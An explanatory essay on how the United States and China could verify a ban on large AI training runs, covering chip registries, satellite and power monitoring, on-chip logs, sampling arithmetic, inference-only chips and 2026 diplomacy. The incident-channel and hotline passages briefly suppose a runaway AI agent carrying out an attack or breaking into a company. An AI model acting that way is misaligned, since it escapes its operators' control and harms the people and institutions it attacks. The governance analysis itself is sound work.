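Kenya could rely on an American inspection partly because it isn't competing with the United States to build frontier models, but China is. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP for two years. Each would be tempted to cheat, especially if it suspected the other was already cheating, so neither would accept the other's word or its certificates.

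Letting foreign inspectors test the models would give good evidence, but both governments would probably refuse. A model's weights are a commercial secret and may be a military one, and an inspector with enough access to check a model thoroughly might also be able to copy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says the ideal method would show each side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers how this might work for five families of agreement. According to IAPS, which contributed to the report, its assumptions about the technology and the politics are deliberately pessimistic.

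Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a DeepMind language model), suggested inspecting chips instead of models, and several later proposals build on his design. He assumes that a state will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as a secret training run would probably be discovered.

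### Why inspectors would count chips

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can produce fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for a bomb. The same chips can train a medical model or a forbidden one. Governments want to keep the civilian benefits of both technologies, so inspectors have to check how the owners use the machines.

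The comparison fails in other respects. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip used in a forbidden run looks like any other unless something recorded its work. A bomb also needs a roughly fixed amount of material, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one, while the computation needed for a dangerous AI skill keeps falling. Copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall for inspectors to measure, and Shavit acknowledges that the copies can run on consumer hardware.

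A limit on training is easier to verify than a limit on deployment. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that verifying an AI ban is practically impossible, because leading projects may be secret and the technology has many users and spreads quickly into other systems. This is a good argument against policing everyone who uses a model, but it is less convincing for the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford and which are hard to hide. However, a limit on training may come too late. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if dangerous systems already exist, governments would have to focus on who runs them.

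### How big a forbidden run would be

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip would do:

10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,000 chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but the rest of the server and the cooling bring the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The site would need about 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 32 megawatts.

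A state could use fewer chips by spreading the run over a longer period. Over a year, it would need about 8,000 chips and 8 to 11 megawatts. Over two years, it would need half as many chips, though the model might be out of date by then.

A lower limit would be much harder to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days and less than half a megawatt of power.

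### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors would have to find any chips that a state had hidden and learn what it was using its declared chips for. No single method does both, so most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, describes six layers of verification. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
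| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Feasible for new chips, because few factories make them | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Satellite images and power data | Buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use typical of a data centre | In use for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, cabling, signs of tampering | Familiar from arms control, but needs consent | Access to military and commercial secrets |
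| Network monitoring | How much data the chips exchange | Experimental | Training methods that need little communication |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared calculation gives the declared result | Experimental | Work that the owner never declared |
| Features built into chips | A log of the chip's work, or a lock on some uses | Some components exist | Owners can tamper with chips; many older ones lack the features |
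| Whistleblowers | First-hand accounts of hidden sites or false records | Possible now | Fear of punishment |
| Intelligence | Intercepted messages, informers' reports | In use | Hard to show to others without exposing the source |

A registry would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If one state had all of these, it could do about 30 runs like the one in the example at the same time.

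Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific data centres, though it looked just for large sites.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place next to a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a supermarket or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result suggests that a satellite would probably spot the 90-day run and could easily miss the two-year one.

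Those results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state making a serious effort might hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records can help inspectors identify data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts, so a 45-megawatt data centre could pass for one of them. Inspectors would also need the utility's records, which a cheating state could withhold or falsify.

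People can reveal activity that technical monitoring misses. An engineer at a secret site may tell a foreign government about it, and a change in what researchers publish can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so silence would be a weaker clue today. An engineer in an authoritarian country might also risk prison or worse by talking, and a small site has fewer employees who could talk.

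A government that learns about a hidden site from a spy may be unable to prove the site exists without endangering the spy. Six of the eight proposals would instead let the government demand a visit at short notice. The other state would then have to open the site or explain its refusal.

Several imperfect methods work best together when they don't share a weakness, as with repeated inspections of a model. A state could evade two methods at once by putting its chips in a tunnel beside a smelter, which would hide them from satellites and disguise their electricity use.

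### Checking declared chips

Inspectors visiting a declared data centre would compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry and look for signs that someone had opened or altered the chips. If a state didn't want foreigners in the building, it could remove the storage and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests.

Visits are harder if the data centre is on a military base, where inspectors might see other secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, discusses keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. It also discusses separating AI from other computing, which it rates as highly feasible within one or two years. Without that separation, inspectors can't learn much about AI work from a building's total power use, since half of it might go to weather forecasting.

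Between visits, devices on the cables connecting the chips could measure how much data they exchange. This could help reveal a large training run, because thousands of chips training one model have to keep sharing their results, while chips answering customers' requests can work in much smaller groups. An agreement could also limit the speed of the connections between groups, which would make a large training run impractically slow. Neither measure requires inspectors to read the data. But researchers are developing ways to train models with less communication, and a state could use them to make a forbidden run look more like ordinary use.

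Inspectors could also check a state's records by repeating some of the training. The owner would declare each training run and keep a record of its data, settings and intermediate results. To stop the owner from rewriting the record later, inspectors would receive a hash of it in advance, which is a short code calculated from the record that changes if the record is altered even slightly. Inspectors would then choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it on a machine that both sides trusted, and compare the results.

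Shavit lists several reasons why inspectors couldn't repeat the whole training run. It would cost as much as the original, the owner wouldn't want to hand over the data and weights, and two honest runs may not match exactly because of small hardware differences. Inspectors would need to allow for these differences without letting a cheat use them to hide violations.

Inspectors would face a similar problem with chips that the owner claimed were only answering customers' requests. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes requiring at least one of three measures before relying on such checks to slow training substantially. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or check outputs so closely that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry hidden information. The post's author knew of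 no prototype that had met any of these standards. Even 95% might be too low for a large fleet. If a state had 640,000 declared chips, the unaccounted 5% would equal the computation of 32,000 chips, enough for the training run in the example.

Chips could store evidence of the training they are used for. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. An inspector who later finds the hash can ask the owner for a training record that leads to exactly those weights. The pauses are random because an owner who could predict one could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

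Other proposals would have chips stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. Nvidia used a similar lock, built on protected software, to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips, but miners eventually got around it. A government would have more money and expertise than the miners did, and would have the chips for years. Shavit responds that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways an inspector could see.

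Both sides would also have to trust the chip's designer. Chinese officials might suspect that an American company had added a way to spy on their data centres or switch them off, while American officials might worry that a Chinese chip left some of its work out of the log. Shavit's design would also leave a gap, because some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors can reliably tell training from other uses of AI chips, such as climate modelling.

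### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a state declares 3.2 million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for the 10^26 run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they miss every misused chip is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. The sample doesn't need to grow with the fleet as long as the misused share stays at 1%. But the same 32,000 chips would be only 0.16% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so inspectors would need to sample about 1,900 for the same chance.

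The 95% chance of finding a misused chip holds only if the check always reveals misuse. If half of the misused chips passed it, the chance would fall to 78%. Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, a chip in constant use has a 95% chance of recording at least one in 30 days, so missing snapshots would barely reduce the inspectors' chances. Shavit notes that a snapshot from before the run passed the limit does not prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. Inspections planned with his formula therefore reliably catch only runs at least twice the limit, so inspectors who want to enforce a limit of 10^26 would have to plan for one of 5 × 10^25.

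The calculation also assumes that the state has declared every chip. If it hid the 32,000 chips in a tunnel, inspectors could examine all 3.2 million declared chips and find nothing wrong.

Inspecting chips to catch large training runs would be manageable. Shavit estimated that it would take about 232,000 checks a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million chips, with 90% probability and within 30 days of the run's end. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would take about 2.4 million checks a year, even with slower chips than he assumed in the first estimate.

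False alarms could do more damage between rivals than in an ordinary inspection. If inspectors checked 300 chips a month and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would accuse an innocent state three or four times a year. A government looking for an excuse to leave the agreement could use any of these accusations. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a second test and on a deadline for the accused state to explain the first result.

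### Chips that can't train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed building the limit into the chips themselves. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explained their working paper to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, the United States and China would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, so people could keep using the AI systems they already had.

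Training changes a model's weights and inference doesn't, so a chip with one model's weights permanently built into its circuits can be used for inference but not for training. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, says that such chips already exist but aren't very attractive to buyers because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would make them a better investment.

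The proposal would make verification simpler over time. Inspectors would only need to confirm that a chip was inference-only, not find out what it had been used for. As states retired their older chips, inspectors would have fewer to monitor. Until then, governments would have to register the older chips and check that nobody was training with them. Fithian thinks governments could find most of these chips because a business that spends $10 million on computers reports it to the tax authorities. But a secret government programme would leave no such record.

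Fithian also argues that cheating would matter only on a huge scale. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI.

This argument is strong at the start of a pause but weakens as the pause goes on. If training became more efficient at the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, then after ten years a developer could match today's 10^26 run with about one H100 running for 90 days. At the slowest rate they considered plausible, the developer would need about 85 H100s for the same period. Progress would probably slow if nobody could run large experiments, but researchers could still test ideas on small models. The Mint article acknowledges that the length of the pause would depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

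*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip built around one model architecture (the pattern of calculations a model performs), with weights that the owner can replace. A company could install a new version of its model without buying new hardware, but the chip could also run an illegally trained model. Holliday suggests that inference-only chips could accept only approved models, which would again require both countries to trust a lock and whoever controlled it.

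Inference can also be part of training. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes computation that serves customers from computation that a developer uses to run models as part of training new ones. Inference-only chips could generate the attempted answers for reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model, generating those answers took a quarter of the computation for reinforcement learning. A state could do that quarter openly and would have to hide only the other three quarters.

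Smaller companies have a different objection. When the heads of the largest developers called for a slowdown in September, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his institute, which the United Arab Emirates backs, is about six months behind the leaders. A ten-year pause could make that gap permanent. The researchers acknowledge the danger and say regulators would have to stop the leading companies from exploiting their position. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work.

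Politics may be the biggest obstacle, as Holliday says. Neither government currently wants a pause, but the paper assumes that both do and would keep to one if each could verify that the other was complying.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping took a much smaller step at the White House in September 2026. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, so an AI agent that broke into a single company might not qualify. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid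 AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The Chinese account of the September meeting said that AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on defence and foreign policy, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

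The two presidents met again in China in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

The November promise has no provision for verification either, and checking compliance would be very difficult. Inspectors could count every chip in a military data centre without learning whether an officer had considered a machine's advice or simply approved it. To find that out, they would have to see how the armed forces make decisions in a crisis, which neither country would allow.

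### Whether to build trust or tools first

War on the Rocks argues for starting with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union took two such steps that did not require either side to let inspectors see its weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 they agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risk, whose work later expanded to cyber crises.

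Arms control also looks unpromising at the moment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. They may be even less willing to limit AI while they don't know how useful it will be to their armed forces.

But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. And a hotline can't show whether a message is true. If Beijing said a runaway AI agent, not its army, had carried out an attack, Washington would have no way of checking.

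Others want to build verification tools first. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that verification technology would let both countries control the pace of AI development without naively trusting each other. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. On this view, governments reject limits partly because they can't check compliance, so building the tools shouldn't wait until governments want a deal.

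The history of nuclear testing supports this view to some extent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Over the following decades, researchers improved methods for detecting underground explosions, which made a full ban easier to check, and in 1996 countries adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. But that treaty has never entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

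Two governments can open an incident channel, such as a hotline, within weeks. A chip with a reliable log takes longer because it has to be designed, manufactured and installed, and data centres will keep using today's chips for years. If the United States and China wait for a crisis, they may want a limit immediately and have no good way to check it. It therefore makes sense to open the incident channel and fund verification research now. Governments don't need a treaty to do the research, since each can test the methods in its own data centres.

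Rival states need to be careful about what they build, because a lock that enforces a treaty could also let one government shut down another's hospitals or banks, and logs meant for inspectors could help a state monitor its own citizens. A small joint trial would let both sides look for these problems before they depend on the equipment. For example, they could set up a few hundred ordinary chips with no secrets on them at a university in Singapore, and have one team try to hide a training run while the other tries to find it.
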